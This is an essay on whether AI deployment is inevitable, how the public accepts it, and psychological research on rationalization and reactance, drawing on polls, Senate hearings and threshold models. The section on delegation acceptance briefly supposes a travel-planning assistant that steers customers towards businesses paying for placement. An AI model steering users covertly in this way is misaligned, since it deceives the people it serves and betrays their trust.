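# Inevitable but Unwelcome: AI Deployment, Public Acceptance and the History of Resisted Technologies

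## What "inevitable", "used" and "accepted" mean

Technological inevitability is the claim that a technology will come into use whatever any single company, government or public decides. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling. He later predicted that the pace of change would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*. Many people who build, fund or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) now speak of it in similar terms. Public acceptance, by contrast, is the judgment that a technology's presence in society is desirable, or at least legitimate.

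More than a billion people use AI, and in some countries most people think it is bad for society. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users for that company alone. Three weeks later, ABC News's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) put the share of Americans who think it is bad at 57%. The two figures cover different populations, since OpenAI's users live all over the world, and opinion outside the United States is often more favourable. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) sorted 40,960 respondents from 24 countries into eleven groups by their values, and found that the share viewing AI favourably ranged from 49% to 62% across the groups. The puzzle is therefore limited to particular countries, where a technology that many people regard as unstoppable has gained users much faster than approval. It is unclear whether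 approval will catch up, or whether its absence will matter.

### Four claims in "AI is inevitable"

Someone who calls AI inevitable may mean that somebody will invent it, that it will be available somewhere, that organisations will deploy it for a given use in a given place, or that everyone will have to live with it. These claims need different evidence.

The claim about invention mostly concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction author, published the first statement that a technological "singularity" was bound to come. The singularity is a point past which progress runs too fast for human life to continue in its familiar form. Vinge thought the route there "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil later proposed a mechanism,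 in which each technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, but a successor takes over on a steeper curve, so technology as a whole never stops accelerating. He puts the singularity in the mid-2040s and calls it our "destiny". The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a weaker claim. He argues that a "posthuman" future will come only if present trends continue and superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one, is feasible. He thinks both conditions are likely to hold but not guaranteed.

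Fisher and Severini call Vinge and Kurzweil's position strong and Bostrom's weak. The weak position is much easier to defend, but it is no longer a claim of inevitability, because whether a likely event happens can still depend on what people do. Kurzweil's argument does not show that any particular product or use is inevitable, because technology as a whole can keep advancing while each technology levels off and gives way to another.

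Availability is a more modest claim, and a strong one for existing technology. At the US Senate's hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, William Dally, a senior vice president of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". His reason was that AI algorithms are already public, and nobody can recall a published algorithm. That argument does not apply to systems that nobody has built yet. But *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of those hearings, describes other industry witnesses who treated future development as equally unstoppable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who concluded that attempts to pause it were unfeasible. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as that rival companies or countries would carry on regardless, which may be true but needs its own support.

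Deployment happens one decision at a time. A hospital buys diagnostic software, a police force adopts face recognition, a bank uses a model to score loan applications, and in each case identifiable people could have decided otherwise. Technologies also face veto points between invention and use, where one group, such as a planning board, a retailer or a court, can block or delay them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) complains that AI is entering healthcare, policing and finance "as if its integration was inevitable rather than a political choice". The paper also finds the belief that AI's course is fixed among people who otherwise agree on little: those who fear that AI will end humanity and want central control of it, accelerationists who reject regulation, and some critical scholars who think reform is futile.

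A claim about deployment is only worth arguing over if it specifies the technology, the use, the place and the date. "AI will transform medicine" is nearly impossible to refute, but "By 2030 most German hospitals will let software read mammograms without a radiologist" could turn out false, and a regulator or a doctors' association could help prevent the change.

The strongest claim is that everyone will have to live with AI. In Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), Avriel Epps, an assistant professor at the University of California, Riverside, grants that the underlying technology is here to stay, but denies that it must enter every part of life or become indispensable. Arun Bahl, who runs an AI company, similarly says in the same article that "some version" of AI is inevitable, but that people can still choose which. But James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University, suggests in Dazed's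 *Not everyone wants to use AI* that using AI may no longer be optional. The article also reports the accusation that companies add AI to existing products through "dark patterns", interface designs that trick people into doing things they did not intend. Even someone who avoids all these products may apply for a loan at a bank that uses AI to score applicants.

The four claims imply one another in only one direction. If everyone has to live with a technology, then somebody has deployed it, it is available somewhere, and somebody invented it, but none of the reverse steps holds. European shoppers and retailers kept out genetically modified food that was on sale elsewhere, and opponents stopped nuclear power plants that engineers knew how to build. So a good argument that AI will keep improving, or that copies of it will always be obtainable, lends little support to a forecast about schools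 in one country. The opposite mistake is to treat a local refusal as a limit on the technology itself. A town that turns down a data centre has decided what happens on its own land, but the computing may move elsewhere.

### What a count of users measures

Use is the number of people or organisations that operate a technology or receive its services, willingly or not. The usual figures don't record motive. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion users includes enthusiasts, pupils whose classmates all have ChatGPT, and employees whose managers expect them to use it. The company also claims more than two million business customers, as CTV News reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), but a firm's decision to buy doesn't show that its staff want the product. The user figure also omits people whom AI affects through somebody else's account, such as patients whose doctors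 consult it.

Surveys can separate use from approval by asking about each. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, with 589 American adults and 100 applications of AI, half personal and half organisational. Each participant saw twelve. Participants first reported their agreement with statements such as "I personally do this" for personal applications, and with "Organizations in my country do this" for organisational ones. They later rated how acceptable each application was on a scale from 1 to 7. A participant could therefore report that organisations use AI in a certain way and also rate that use completely unacceptable.

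### Three kinds of acceptance, and resignation

"Acceptance" is ambiguous too. Koenig (2025), in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, separates three meanings that research on AI attitudes tends to run together.

User acceptance is a person's willingness to use AI as a tool. Someone who translates a letter with it can see roughly how well it worked, and cares mainly whether it is useful and easy to use.

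Delegation acceptance is the willingness to hand a task or decision to AI whose workings one cannot fully inspect. A travel-planning assistant, for example, may suggest a pleasant hotel while steering the customer towards businesses that pay for placement. Trust matters more here, as do safeguards that can substitute for it: openness about how the system works, explanations of its results, and a way to correct them. Often someone else delegates on a person's behalf. A patient whose doctor uses AI for a prognosis has to trust the doctor and the hospital as well as the software.

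Societal acceptance is agreement that the technology should spread through society at all. It depends on how people think the technology affects jobs, elections, fairness or the environment, and may have little to do with their own experience with a chatbot.

One person can hold all three attitudes, and they can conflict. A translator may work faster with AI, refuse to let it sign off a contract, and believe that it is ruining the profession. The ABC News poll suggests a similar conflict, since half of Americans called AI good for them personally but only 42% called it good for society. The international survey that Flanders and Nungsari analysed asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. That question comes closest to measuring societal acceptance, but it leaves open whether respondents would use any particular system. A company that cites its user numbers as proof that the public has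 accepted AI is using evidence of use to support a conclusion about society.

People also accept or reject particular uses of AI far more than AI in general, so even within one country there is no single answer to whether people accept AI. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, ratings ran from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variation in individual judgments. Thanking an AI assistant was the most acceptable item. Five perceived qualities predicted an application's average rating very accurately: how risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural it seemed, and whether it seemed to weaken accountability.

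Resignation outwardly resembles these kinds of acceptance, but it means putting up with a technology one disapproves of because resisting seems pointless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow describe people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They treat this resignation as a rational response to surveillance by companies, and argue that routine business practices encourage it.

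Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, extend the idea to AI, drawing on workshops with German pupils aged 15 to 18. The pupils used ChatGPT for schoolwork and many were keen on it, but they also repeatedly said they had little influence and little hope for the future. "I think we're all just getting dumber," said one. They risked falling behind in class if they gave the tools up, but using them made them doubt their own abilities. Siebold and colleagues connect this resignation to dependence on digital services, the power of the AI industry and the constant message that AI is inevitable. Workshops like these can show that such resignation exists and how pupils experience it, but not how common it is, or how much of it comes from talk of inevitability and how much from the difficulty of staying off one's phone. Siebold and colleagues also argue that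 resignation helps to keep digital capitalism stable, but this is social theory that the workshops did not test.

A resigned person counts as a user in a company's statistics and may well count as an opponent in a poll. They still disapprove of the technology, so they might join a campaign against it once the campaign seemed to have a chance of winning. Someone who had come to accept the technology would have no reason to join.

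### Why certainty and approval are separate questions

Use and acceptance can combine in any of four ways, and familiar technologies fill every cell.

| | Most people accept it | Many people object to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide use** | Electric lighting | Companies' collection of personal data online |
| **Little use** | The artificial heart | Genetically modified food in European shops |

Few patients have an artificial heart, but hardly anyone campaigns against the device, so low use does not imply disapproval. By contrast, nearly everyone takes part in data collection, though many would prefer not to. Based on the ABC News figures, AI in the United States belongs in the same category as data collection, though not by a wide margin.

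Inevitability and acceptance are independent in the same way. Calling a deployment inevitable is a forecast, accepting it is a value judgment, and neither entails the other. Ageing is certain and few people welcome it. People think hurricanes are bad, and for that reason they build sea walls and buy insurance. Michael Rothschild, who argued that capitalism is inevitable, held instead that taking sides about a natural phenomenon is "a waste of time and mental energy", a line that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes as typical of this way of thinking. But a public that could not prevent a deployment of AI would still have reasons to judge it, since the judgment bears on who pays, who is liable and which safeguards apply.

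If a deployment is inevitable, public rejection will not stop it, so showing that rejection could stop it refutes the claim that it is inevitable. An inevitable deployment could still meet any amount of disapproval.

Believing that a technology is inevitable may change what people think of it, and what they think of it may in turn determine whether it arrives. Simple comparisons do not establish either effect. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accept more of its uses, but they surveyed everyone only once, and people who like AI presumably also seek it out. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares survey rounds from before and after chatbots became popular. Average acceptance fell in five of seven scenarios, and the share of answers rating a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Familiarity had evidently not made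 people more accepting by then, although a few years may be too short a test.

There are four main views about unwelcome technologies that are said to be inevitable. Some people expect the public to accept a technology in time, as it becomes familiar and its benefits become clear. Others think people can go on using a technology indefinitely without approving of it, because they depend on it or see no way to avoid it. A third group points to genetically modified food and nuclear power as proof that opposition can stop a technology, at least in some places and for some decades. A fourth group sees inevitability as a story that interested parties tell. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of texts by AI executives, argues that the story serves to justify investment and make caution look like hostility to progress, though a prediction made for those reasons could still turn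 out to be correct.

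## Why AI deployment is called inevitable

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate whole jobs, makes one of the fullest arguments for AI's inevitability. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers may delay the water, but it still reaches the bottom. This is technological determinism, the theory that technology follows its own path and society has to adapt to it.

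Most scholars of technology prefer the theory of social shaping, in which what gets built, and in what form, depends on people's choices and conflicts, but public figures tend to talk like determinists. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) gives the example of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, who describes AI as a force acting on Americans from outside. Yet he also thinks a shorter working week and higher taxes on the rich could change the outcome, so he treats only part of the future as fixed.

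### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues begin by pointing out that each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before somebody had learned to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, several people often make the same invention at about the same time. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. AI seems to fit the pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020.

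Double inventions suggest that if one inventor gives up, another will probably succeed. This supports the claim that somebody will invent a given technology, but the evidence is one-sided because a list of double inventions cannot include feasible devices that nobody built. The evidence also does not show who will use the invention or for what.

Rivals have a reason to carry on even when they would rather stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that leading AI companies agree a slowdown may become necessary, but that none can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, two labs would both rather slow down together than race each other. But if one lab slows down, the other can take the lead by racing, and if one lab races, the other falls behind by slowing down. Each lab therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and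 both end up worse off than if they had slowed down together.

States face similar pressure. A study summarised by PoliSciData found that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is spread more widely among states and competition between them is stronger. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits rejects the inevitability argument in ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated* (2026), but even he finds it compelling for national security, where a country that holds back may face an enemy that did not. He objects that this reasoning favours arms races over arms control.

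Rivalry makes continued invention likely, and it makes deployment likely among organizations that compete with each other, such as armies and software companies. It is little help in predicting whether a small town's police will adopt face recognition, because they have no competitors.

An agreement can also change the incentives. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that these employees had asked the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI down. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", calls for an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, in which AI builds AI. Notebookcheck points out that it does not ask anyone to stop now. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies. However, Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust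 law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent the labs from pausing together. To that extent, the race depends on rules that legislators could change, although they would still need other countries to cooperate and a way to check compliance.

A simpler argument is that knowledge cannot be withdrawn once it is public. Dally says this of published algorithms, and it applies even more strongly to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the numerical parameters that make them work. A government that outlaws such a model still cannot find every copy. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

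For models that developers have already released, this comes close to proving that AI will remain available somewhere, though not that any given hospital will install it. Governments can still decide whether to allow the release of future models. Nvidia and other large technology firms have urged US policymakers not to ban open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE, which suggests the firms think a ban could make a difference.

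The argument most relevant to deployment comes from Barnett and colleagues, who think societies can give up a technology only if something else does the job about as well and nearly as cheaply. Coal, oil and gas could substitute for nuclear energy, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues regard human cloning as a weak counterexample, because a cloning programme would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. AI could bring large gains quickly in almost every kind of work.

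They also expect employers to eventually replace workers instead of giving them better tools. In their example, a cleaner with an excellent vacuum still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They apply the same reasoning to nearly every job.

This argument best fits an organisation, such as a software company, that keeps the gains from AI and would lose customers by refusing it. It does not fit a court well, because a court will not go out of business if it keeps its human judges, and the defendants who would suffer from a bad system are not the people who would save money on it. Barnett and colleagues rule out giving up the technology altogether but concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", so they leave open when a particular use will arrive in a particular country and under what rules. If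 they are right about jobs, people who never use AI will still have to live in an economy built around it. That would support the broadest kind of inevitability, but they give no date for it.

Technological determinism seems more plausible over longer periods and larger areas. Competition may well eliminate countries or companies that refuse a powerful technology over a century, but a local council vote may decide whether a town has it in the next five years.

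Barnett and colleagues favor automation because they think it would bring abundance and medical cures, not because they think it is inevitable. But since they do think it is inevitable, they conclude that their only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for somebody else to do so. A rebuttal on the Cosmos Institute's blog objects that this reasoning lets people who accelerate a harmful technology escape blame. The objection has some force even if automation is inevitable, because a society with ten more years to prepare may fare much better.

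### The case against believing it

Many critics care less about whether the forecast is true than about what people use it for. In *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that the people selling AI want everyone else to give up their say voluntarily. They recommend regulation, individual refusal and labour contracts that keep workers in control. They point to the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood scriptwriters, who feared that studios would have chatbots draft scripts and then pay people the lower rate for rewriting them. The writers were disputing the terms on which studios could use AI, and those terms were negotiable whether or not chatbots were here to stay.

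The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the prospect of artificial general intelligence gives the whole debate a "veneer of inevitability", because if one company fails to build it, another will. It said this gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use, and investors a reason to keep paying for data centres. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's effect on the climate on the grounds that people will not coordinate to solve climate change anyway. On that view, advanced AI offers the best hope of a solution, which justifies its emissions now.

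AI Now thinks that warnings of catastrophe have much the same effect, since they make AI seem all-powerful and encourage countries to race for it. A warning helped to start an earlier race, for the atomic bomb. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible and hinting at German interest in uranium. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, though Technology and Society notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort of its own.

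People were declaring resistance to technology futile before chatbots existed. The writer L. M. Sacasas named this habit the "Borg complex" after the *Star Trek* aliens who tell their victims that resistance is futile. The Frailest Thing's *Borg Complex* (2013) lists eight symptoms, including using "Luddite" as a casual insult, paying lip service to concerns before dismissing them, and predicting a bleak future for anyone who refuses to adapt. A person can have a Borg complex without being enthusiastic about technology, and may even be furious that resistance is hopeless. Sacasas mainly objects that the rhetoric ends discussion and relieves everyone of responsibility, because nobody can be blamed for something inevitable.

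His examples also show that such predictions can fail. The technology executive Phil Libin made a "firm prediction" that in as little as three years he would wear only glasses that displayed augmented information, and that going without it would seem "barbaric". Three years later, almost everyone who wore glasses still wore ordinary ones.

*Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) adds that inevitability narratives present technology as advancing independently of human activity and interests. The paper collects cases of people defying these narratives and sorts the cases into the four kinds of action named in its title. They show that some people have a choice, but they cannot show how much the choices of a few people affect everyone else.

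In *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, Britt Paris (2026), a scholar of information infrastructure, asks, "If AI is inevitable, why is it being shoved down our throats?" A company may sincerely believe that everyone will soon use an AI assistant and still advertise heavily, because people might choose a competitor's. Since a marketing campaign may reflect this competition, it is poor evidence of unstoppable demand.

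A forecast that serves the forecaster can still be right, and the companies' interests are mixed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that the people with the most to lose from a slowdown were lobbying hardest for regulation. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, had suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if its peers agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Critics see self-interest in these positions too. They accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", meaning that it advertises its products by calling them dangerous, and they suspect that large companies want rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Since self-interest can explain both calling AI unstoppable and asking for help to slow it, the companies' motives are not much use for deciding whether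 AI can be slowed.

Bender and Hanna call chatbots a parlour trick, and AI Now stressed the "shallowness" of the models of 2025. Progress since then has undercut both descriptions. The critics' argument about agency does not depend on them, because people still decide where to use even a very capable system.

### How senators set aside a pause

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach's study of six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, identifies three assumptions that industry witnesses introduced and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it are advancing American values. Leach was looking for assumptions that shape how people think a new technology should be governed. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented,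 and the technology industry was the largest group. She then coded the testimony statement by statement, usually in passages of about three lines, and grouped the passages into themes.

People often assumed that AI deployment was inevitable without saying so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that his company could give people and institutions time to come to grips with AI, or it could build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false dichotomy because in both options the company builds the system, and only the timing and manner of its release differ.

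Two witnesses at the second hearing, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, dismissed a pause because he did not expect one, without first arguing that it would be a bad idea. He said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. He also thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

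That left narrower measures, such as the "precision regulation" recommended by Christina Montgomery of IBM, which would set rules for specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Leach also notices that the industry's witnesses seemed to contradict themselves by describing AI as unstoppable but so fragile that heavy regulation might stall it. Both claims can be true if AI will advance somewhere regardless but America could lose its lead. In that case, the witnesses were defending a national advantage, which senators could have weighed against the risks of moving quickly.

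Leach's study shows Blumenthal treating an outcome that Congress could influence as something to predict. Leach quotes representative passages and does not count how often each view came up, so the study cannot show how many senators shared his view. It also cannot show that senators would have supported a pause if they had thought one possible, since some were also worried about China.

### How a false forecast can come true

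Predicting that people will do something can make them more likely to do it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) shows how a small difference between individuals can change what a whole group does. In its model, everyone chooses between two options, such as joining a riot or staying out, and each person's threshold is the number of others who must join first. If a hundred people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first breaks a window, the second follows, and soon all hundred are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

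The same reasoning applies to ten firms deciding whether to adopt an AI system. Suppose one firm will adopt unprompted, two will adopt once two others have, and the remaining seven will adopt once 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 others have, respectively. The first firm adopts, but no other firm follows because each needs to see at least two adopters.

Then a consultancy falsely convinces all ten firms that two of them are adopting. Three go ahead: the one willing to adopt alone and the two that were waiting for two others. When the firms learn the truth, those two have no reason to back out, because each can see two other real adopters. The firm that was waiting for three others then adopts, which makes four and prompts the next, and so on until all ten have the system.

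In Granovetter's notation, F(n) is the number of firms with a threshold of n or less. If firms see or expect n adopters, F(n) of them will adopt in the next round, and the process settles where F(n) = n. Here that happens only at 1 and at 10. Because F(2) = 3, an expectation of two adopters is enough to raise adoption from 1 firm to 10.

A belief can have this effect only when there is a gap in the thresholds. If they had run evenly from 0 to 9, all ten firms would have adopted without any forecast. The process can also reverse if firms drop the system when the number of other users falls below their threshold, which Granovetter's simple version leaves out. If the first adopter withdrew for good, the firm that needs nine others would see only eight and leave, then the firm that needs eight would leave, and so on until nobody used the system. Whether real AI adoption works like this depends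 on firms' actual thresholds, which the model takes as given.

All ten firms adopted the system, but that does not mean it was any good. *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, by Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, presents a related model in which bandwagons can form even when potential adopters hear that an innovation has been unprofitable for others.

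Adoption also doesn't mean that anyone approved. Granovetter warned that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes", and the thresholds in this example show only when a firm will act. Experiments can test whether expecting an outcome also makes people like it, but the model doesn't require their opinions to change. The last firm may have adopted the system because its managers had come to admire it, or because they disliked it but felt unable to remain the only firm without it.

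## How believing a change is certain alters opinion of it

People sometimes come to see an unwelcome change as better because it seems certain or has already happened, which psychologists call rationalization. They can also respond with reactance, an urge to defend a freedom that seems threatened, which makes them value the freedom more and dislike the threat more. Telling people that AI is inevitable could provoke either response. Experiments suggest that the response depends largely on whether people see any chance that the forecast is wrong.

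### How the two responses work

Rationalization starts when a person expects something they do not want and cannot prevent. The easiest way to feel better is then to change their opinion of it. *Rationalization*, a page from psychologist Kristin Laurin's Magic Lab, gives the example of a voter whose party loses an election. The voter may play up the winning party's good points or decide that they never cared much about politics. This takes some self-deception, so it is harder for people who notice themselves doing it.

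The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people dislike inconsistency between their actions and opinions and adjust their opinions to fit. The theory mostly concerns actions people chose. System justification theory extends the idea to arrangements they didn't choose, and proposes that people want to see their society as legitimate even when it disadvantages them. Depending on a system may strengthen this tendency. *A sense of powerlessness fosters system justification* (van der Toorn, Feinberg et al., 2015) found that, in a nationally representative sample of American employees, those who depended more on their job financially saw their supervisor as more legitimate, though this correlation cannot show which caused which.

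The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) sets out its four steps. A person has to believe they have a certain freedom, which means knowing about it and feeling able to use it. Something then threatens or removes it. The person becomes angry and thinks of counterarguments. Finally, they try to get the freedom back by doing the forbidden thing, encouraging others to do it or attacking whoever made the threat. For example, after the United States raised the legal drinking age from 18 to 21, college students who were now under age drank more.

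Reactance depends on some hope of success. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, describe a theory of motivation in which people put in the least effort when resisting is either very easy or impossible. A threat that is hard to beat should therefore produce more resistance than a trivial one, but resistance should drop sharply once the threat looks unbeatable. Knight, Tobin and Hornsey (2014), in *From fighting the system to embracing it*, report that losing control made even people who are especially prone to reactance more inclined to defend the system.

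People can stop resisting a change without coming to approve of it. Rosenberg and colleagues describe people who try to restore a freedom, fail, and accept that they cannot, a state like learned helplessness. This resembles the resignation of the German pupils who used ChatGPT while expecting it to make them "dumber". Unlike rationalization, which improves a person's opinion of AI, resignation leaves it as low as before.

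### Likely, nearly certain and certain

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people rationalize outcomes that have not happened yet. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. The survey opened with a forecast from a supposed panel of experts who had predicted the last four elections to within one percentage point. The forecast had five versions, ranging from a 51–43 win for Al Gore through a tie to a 51–43 win for George W. Bush. Respondents then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

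Republicans liked Bush better when his victory seemed more likely, but they also liked Gore better when Gore's did. Democrats showed the same pattern for Gore, but the effect for Bush was weaker and just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with no party showed no effect, which Kay and colleagues took as evidence that people rationalize only outcomes that matter to them. If respondents had simply been joining a bandwagon, the uncommitted should have been the easiest to sway.

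But the forecast also showed how many people supported each candidate, so respondents may have been following the crowd. A second experiment avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a decrease, and either very large or very small. Students found a very large increase less undesirable when it was more likely (the "sweet lemon" of the paper's title) and a very large decrease less desirable when it was less likely ("sour grapes"). The likelihood of a very small change did not affect their opinion of it.

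The effect was limited. Students always preferred tuition decreases to increases, and in the election survey, party loyalty influenced ratings far more than the forecasts did. People's expectations also differed less than the odds they were given. When 183 other students rated the likelihood of the tuition change on a nine-point scale, those who had read "20%" averaged 4.26 and those who had read "80%" averaged 6.00. A confident prediction about AI may likewise fail to convince much of its audience.

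Kay later worked with Laurin and Gavan Fitzsimons on why some studies found rationalization and others found reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), they noticed that studies of rationalization mostly involved things that had already happened or definitely would, while studies of reactance usually left a way around the restriction. In one early reactance experiment, participants wanted a record more after learning that they could not have it as a gift, but they could still have bought it in a shop. The researchers therefore suspected that people rationalize a restriction if it is certain and fight it if it is not.

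In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. The control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the control group, students told the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably, and students told it still needed a vote viewed them less favourably. With about 25 people in each group, neither difference was conclusive. If the wording had no effect, differences at least that large would occur by chance about 4% and 6% of the time. Both differences were clearer among students who often drove in the city, and neither appeared among those who rarely did.

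The second experiment involved 258 American adults and a ban on using a phone while driving. Some read that the ban was definite, some that there was a "quite small" chance of officials voting it down, and some that there was a reasonable chance. A control group read only about the dangers of using a phone while driving. In each group, half read about the United States and half about India. The Indian version tested a rival explanation, that people who read that a law might fail might infer that it had opponents and was therefore a bad law. If that were the explanation, they should also think worse of the law when it applied only to Indians.

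Americans who expected a definite ban rated using a phone while driving as less important to them than the control group did. Those who expected an uncertain ban rated it as more important, and a quite small chance that the ban would fail had about the same effect as a reasonable chance. The wording made no significant difference among people who read about a ban in India. Participants seem to have cared about the restriction because it would apply to them.

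These results seem to conflict with those of Kay and colleagues, who found that people thought better of an outcome as it became more likely, even when it was not certain. A tuition increase with an 80% chance of happening met less hostility than one with a 20% chance, but a phone ban that would very probably pass met more hostility than no ban at all. The findings may differ partly because Kay and colleagues had no group that heard no forecast. Their students may have objected to an 80% chance of an increase more than they would have if nobody had mentioned one. The findings may also differ because a phone ban takes away a freedom, while a new president or a higher bill mostly does not. If so, people may welcome the news that AI will probably improve weather forecasts but resent the news that their employer will probably make them use AI.

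### Before and after a rule takes effect

A change may affect people differently once it has arrived than while they merely expect it. In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) compared people's views in the days just before and after three real changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* describes the studies. San Franciscans surveyed on the Tuesday after a ban on selling plastic water bottles viewed it more favourably than those surveyed on the Tuesday before.

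Shortly before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, Laurin asked smokers there how much of their smoking they did in such places. Those surveyed again after the law took effect lowered their earlier estimates, as if the law restricted them less, but those surveyed again just before it took effect did not. The third study surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration as president and once in the three days after it. They became more positive about his presidency once it had begun, including among those who had wanted another candidate and among those who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

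Participants knew in advance when each of the three changes would happen. If certainty alone were enough to make people rationalize a change, they would have finished doing so before it took effect. Laurin found that the shift in opinion of Trump was associated with a growing sense that his presidency was real. But she published her analysis plan in advance only for the Trump study, and a rise in approval over the first few days is weak evidence of approval a year later.

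Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) looked at a longer period in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*. Using survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants, they concluded that opposition is strongest while a policy is still a plan. According to *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*, a summary by the animal advocacy group Faunalytics, the survey covered 26 European countries in 2005 and 2006, but only Belgium, Scotland and Spain introduced a planned ban on smoking in indoor workplaces between the two rounds. Average opposition fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium, but did not fall significantly in Spain. Granulo and colleagues suggest that Spaniards kept arguing because their ban was partial. That would fit the earlier finding that people resist restrictions that are not absolute,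 but three countries are too few to test this explanation.

In the experiments, British or German participants read about a policy that was either a year away or a year old. The policies included taxes on cars, alcohol and meat, compulsory vaccination, a speed limit on German motorways and a ban on driving to work. People who read about an existing policy scored 16% lower on average on measures such as anger at the government. This held whether or not they generally supported vaccination or speed limits.

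Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to what people pay attention to. In the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025), Böhm says that people at first focus on what they will lose, such as freedom, habits and comfort, and become more aware of the gains for society once the rule is in place. The experiments on the ban on driving to work support this. Participants resisted the ban more if they wrote about their personal losses and less if they read about its intended benefits for society.

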